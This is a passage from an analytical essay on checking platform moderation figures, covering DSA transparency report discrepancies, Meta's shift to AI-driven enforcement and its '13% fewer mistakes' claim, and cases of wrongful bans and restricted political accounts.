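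Outsiders can't re-review removed posts, but they can check whether a platform's disclosures agree with each other. Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025), in *From Reports to Reality*, checked Instagram's first four DSA reports, which all predate the new template. They compared totals with subtotals, the reports with other records, and each report with the previous one.

The first report listed 76.3 million content removals, but its policy categories added up to only 4.9 million, leaving 94% of removals without a stated category. Spam was probably a large part of the gap, since it first appeared as a category in the second report and made up 80% of that report's removals. By the fourth report, the gap had shrunk to under 3%.

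The comparison with other records used the DSA Transparency Database, a public collection of the statements of reasons that platforms must submit for every restriction. Instagram's third report gave 18.0 million account terminations, but the database contained 12.6 million. In the fourth period, the report gave 18.5 million and the database 23.7 million. Missing database records could explain the first difference but not the second. The categories may not match, because the reports count "account terminations" and the database counts "account restrictions".

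Instagram's removals also fell by 91% between the first and fourth reports, from 76.3 million to 6.8 million, and the reports don't explain why. There may have been less violating content, or Instagram may have enforced its rules less or counted removals differently.

Sekwenz and colleagues found that Instagram published an "automation overturn rate" of 8.4%, while TikTok published an accuracy of 98.6%. Subtracting Instagram's figure from 100% gives 91.6%, but this doesn't show that TikTok's filter is better. If Instagram's figure is a share of appealed decisions and TikTok's is a share of all decisions, Instagram could easily have the lower error rate.

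The new template hasn't removed such discrepancies. For the second half of 2025, Trujillo and colleagues compared the numbers of actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their terms and conditions:

| | Transparency report | Database |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 183.9 million |
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 169.2 million |
| Snapchat | 19.8 million | 0.69 million |
| LinkedIn | 4.0 million | 0.15 million |
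| YouTube, user content | 30.0 million | 0.17 million |

The records are also inconsistent about which stage acted. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked none of their database entries as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its entries as not automated, although it acted on the content almost instantly.

These checks can expose figures that need explaining, but they don't measure moderation errors. A platform with poor filters could still file consistent reports, and inconsistencies may come from a badly designed database. Still, if YouTube's two records differ by a factor of about 180, an outsider can't tell which removals its precision of 86.4% describes.

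### Meta's narrower automated removal

In January 2025, Meta announced that its automated systems would focus on illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud. For less severe violations, it would generally wait for a user to report the post. Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals it made in December 2024 might have been mistakes.

In its report for the first quarter of 2025, Meta said that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half since the previous quarter. Over the same period, the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, and the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%.

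One would expect both results from a narrower filter. If a company removes half as many posts with the same precision, it makes half as many wrongful removals without getting better at telling violating posts from acceptable ones. To tell whether Meta's filters had improved, a reader would need to know what share of removals were wrong before and after the change.

The increase in violent content was small in absolute terms but more than a third of the earlier level. By the second quarter of 2026, prevalence had reached 0.20–0.21%, about three times the level before the change. Meta attributes the more recent part of the increase to world events, which is plausible, but no comparison group kept the old rules, so the figures can't separate the effect of those events from that of the policy. The figure for mistakes covers only the United States, while Meta measures prevalence worldwide, so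 comparing the two wouldn't show how many misses Meta accepted for each wrongful removal it avoided.

### The claim that AI makes 13% fewer mistakes

In March 2026, Meta announced that more advanced AI systems would take over more of its enforcement. By June, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026). Meta aimed to automate at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year.

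Meta says that in its latest tests these systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. It is helpful that the company mentions both, since a system could easily improve one by sacrificing the other. But its statements to the press don't explain what counts as a mistake, and the answer could reverse the conclusion. Suppose human reviewers receive a queue with 1,000 violating posts, catch 800 of them and wrongly remove 100 acceptable posts:

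| | Human reviewers | AI, if mistakes are wrongful removals | AI, if mistakes are all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 800 | 880 | 880 |
| Misses | 200 | 120 | 120 |
| Wrongful removals | 100 | 87 | 141 |

In the last column, the AI makes 261 errors of both kinds combined, 13% fewer than the humans' 300, but wrongful removals rise by 41%. Meta's wording fits the middle column somewhat better, because Meta lists the additional violations separately. Publishing the underlying counts would show which column is correct.

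The percentages are also relative to human reviewers, whose error rate Meta doesn't give in these statements. If the reviewers often made mistakes, a system that made 13% fewer would still make many. If the AI has a 13% lower error rate per post but reviews twice as many posts, it makes 74% more mistakes in total than the reviewers.

### Staff accounts

In November 2026, Meta employees described the change to *The Guardian*, and one called the situation "really a mess". *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarizes their accounts that the AI systems often miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and remove posts that they shouldn't. Some teams had shrunk to between half and two thirds of their former size, and users found it harder to get mistakes corrected.

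Meta rejected this description and repeated its test results. It added that the same rules apply to everyone on its platforms and that users can appeal.

Employees may know about failures that don't appear in any published figure, and their accounts can help an auditor decide where to look first. But these accounts can't establish an error rate, because employees hear mostly about cases that went wrong, and those whose colleagues lost their jobs may judge whatever replaced them harshly.

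The employees and Meta could both be right. Suppose 90% of the human reviewers' mistakes were in languages where the AI makes 20% fewer, and the other 10% were in languages where it makes 50% more. Total mistakes would fall by 13%, but moderation would get much worse for users of the second group of languages. Meta could test this by publishing the comparison for each language.

### Wrongly banned accounts and restricted political pages

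Individual cases prove that an error happened, but often not which stage caused it. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes cases that *The New York Times* investigated. Camille Hanson, who taught English to nearly a million followers, lost her accounts over alleged fraud. Meta rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not request another review. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals.

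Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts that the newspaper raised. If so, those bans aren't evidence against the new systems, but the test results for the new systems also don't measure how often the older tools make mistakes.

The cases also show why appeal records understate wrongful bans. Hackers took over the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth organization, and Meta then banned the accounts over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents and contacted Meta employees, but recovered the accounts only after the newspaper intervened. Meta has announced that AI will handle more appeals. If the AI that reviews an appeal tends to make the same mistakes as the one that imposed the ban, it will uphold more wrongful bans, and an error rate based on complaints will fall.

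Wallace reports that in October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during its national day of action. Meta first blamed an unusual amount of activity, such as posts and comments. A day later, it said instead that its security systems had detected a Claude tool reading profiles and posts. Meta also restricted a Florida Senate candidate that month, which it blamed on errors in its systems.

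Meta's second explanation was that a security system suspended the No Kings account. If so, we can learn little from the case about the language models that replaced human reviewers, but it shows that an error rate for content review can leave out some of the most damaging restrictions. Even an overall error rate would have counted the suspension as one error, the same as a 90-minute suspension of an ordinary user's account on a quiet day.

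In Brazil, the campaign of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva complained to the electoral court that Meta was restricting his reach and favoring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. The newspaper *Folha de S. Paulo* reported that Meta employees had acknowledged in internal messages that Lula's accounts were restricted compared with Bolsonaro's. Meta denied treating the candidates unequally and blamed technical errors. It told the court that staff would review any automatic restriction on the campaigns' ad accounts within two hours. Bolsonaro's campaign later complained of unfair treatment too.

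The electoral prosecutor's office argued that the errors varied by candidate and that this undermined Meta's explanation. But a technical error can affect one candidate more than another without anyone intending it, for example if a filter reacts to words that only one campaign uses. Unequal restrictions are therefore weak evidence of deliberate bias, though they are still unequal treatment even if nobody intended them. To measure the difference, independent reviewers would need random samples of each campaign's restricted and unrestricted posts, and would have to label them without knowing the campaign or Meta's decision.
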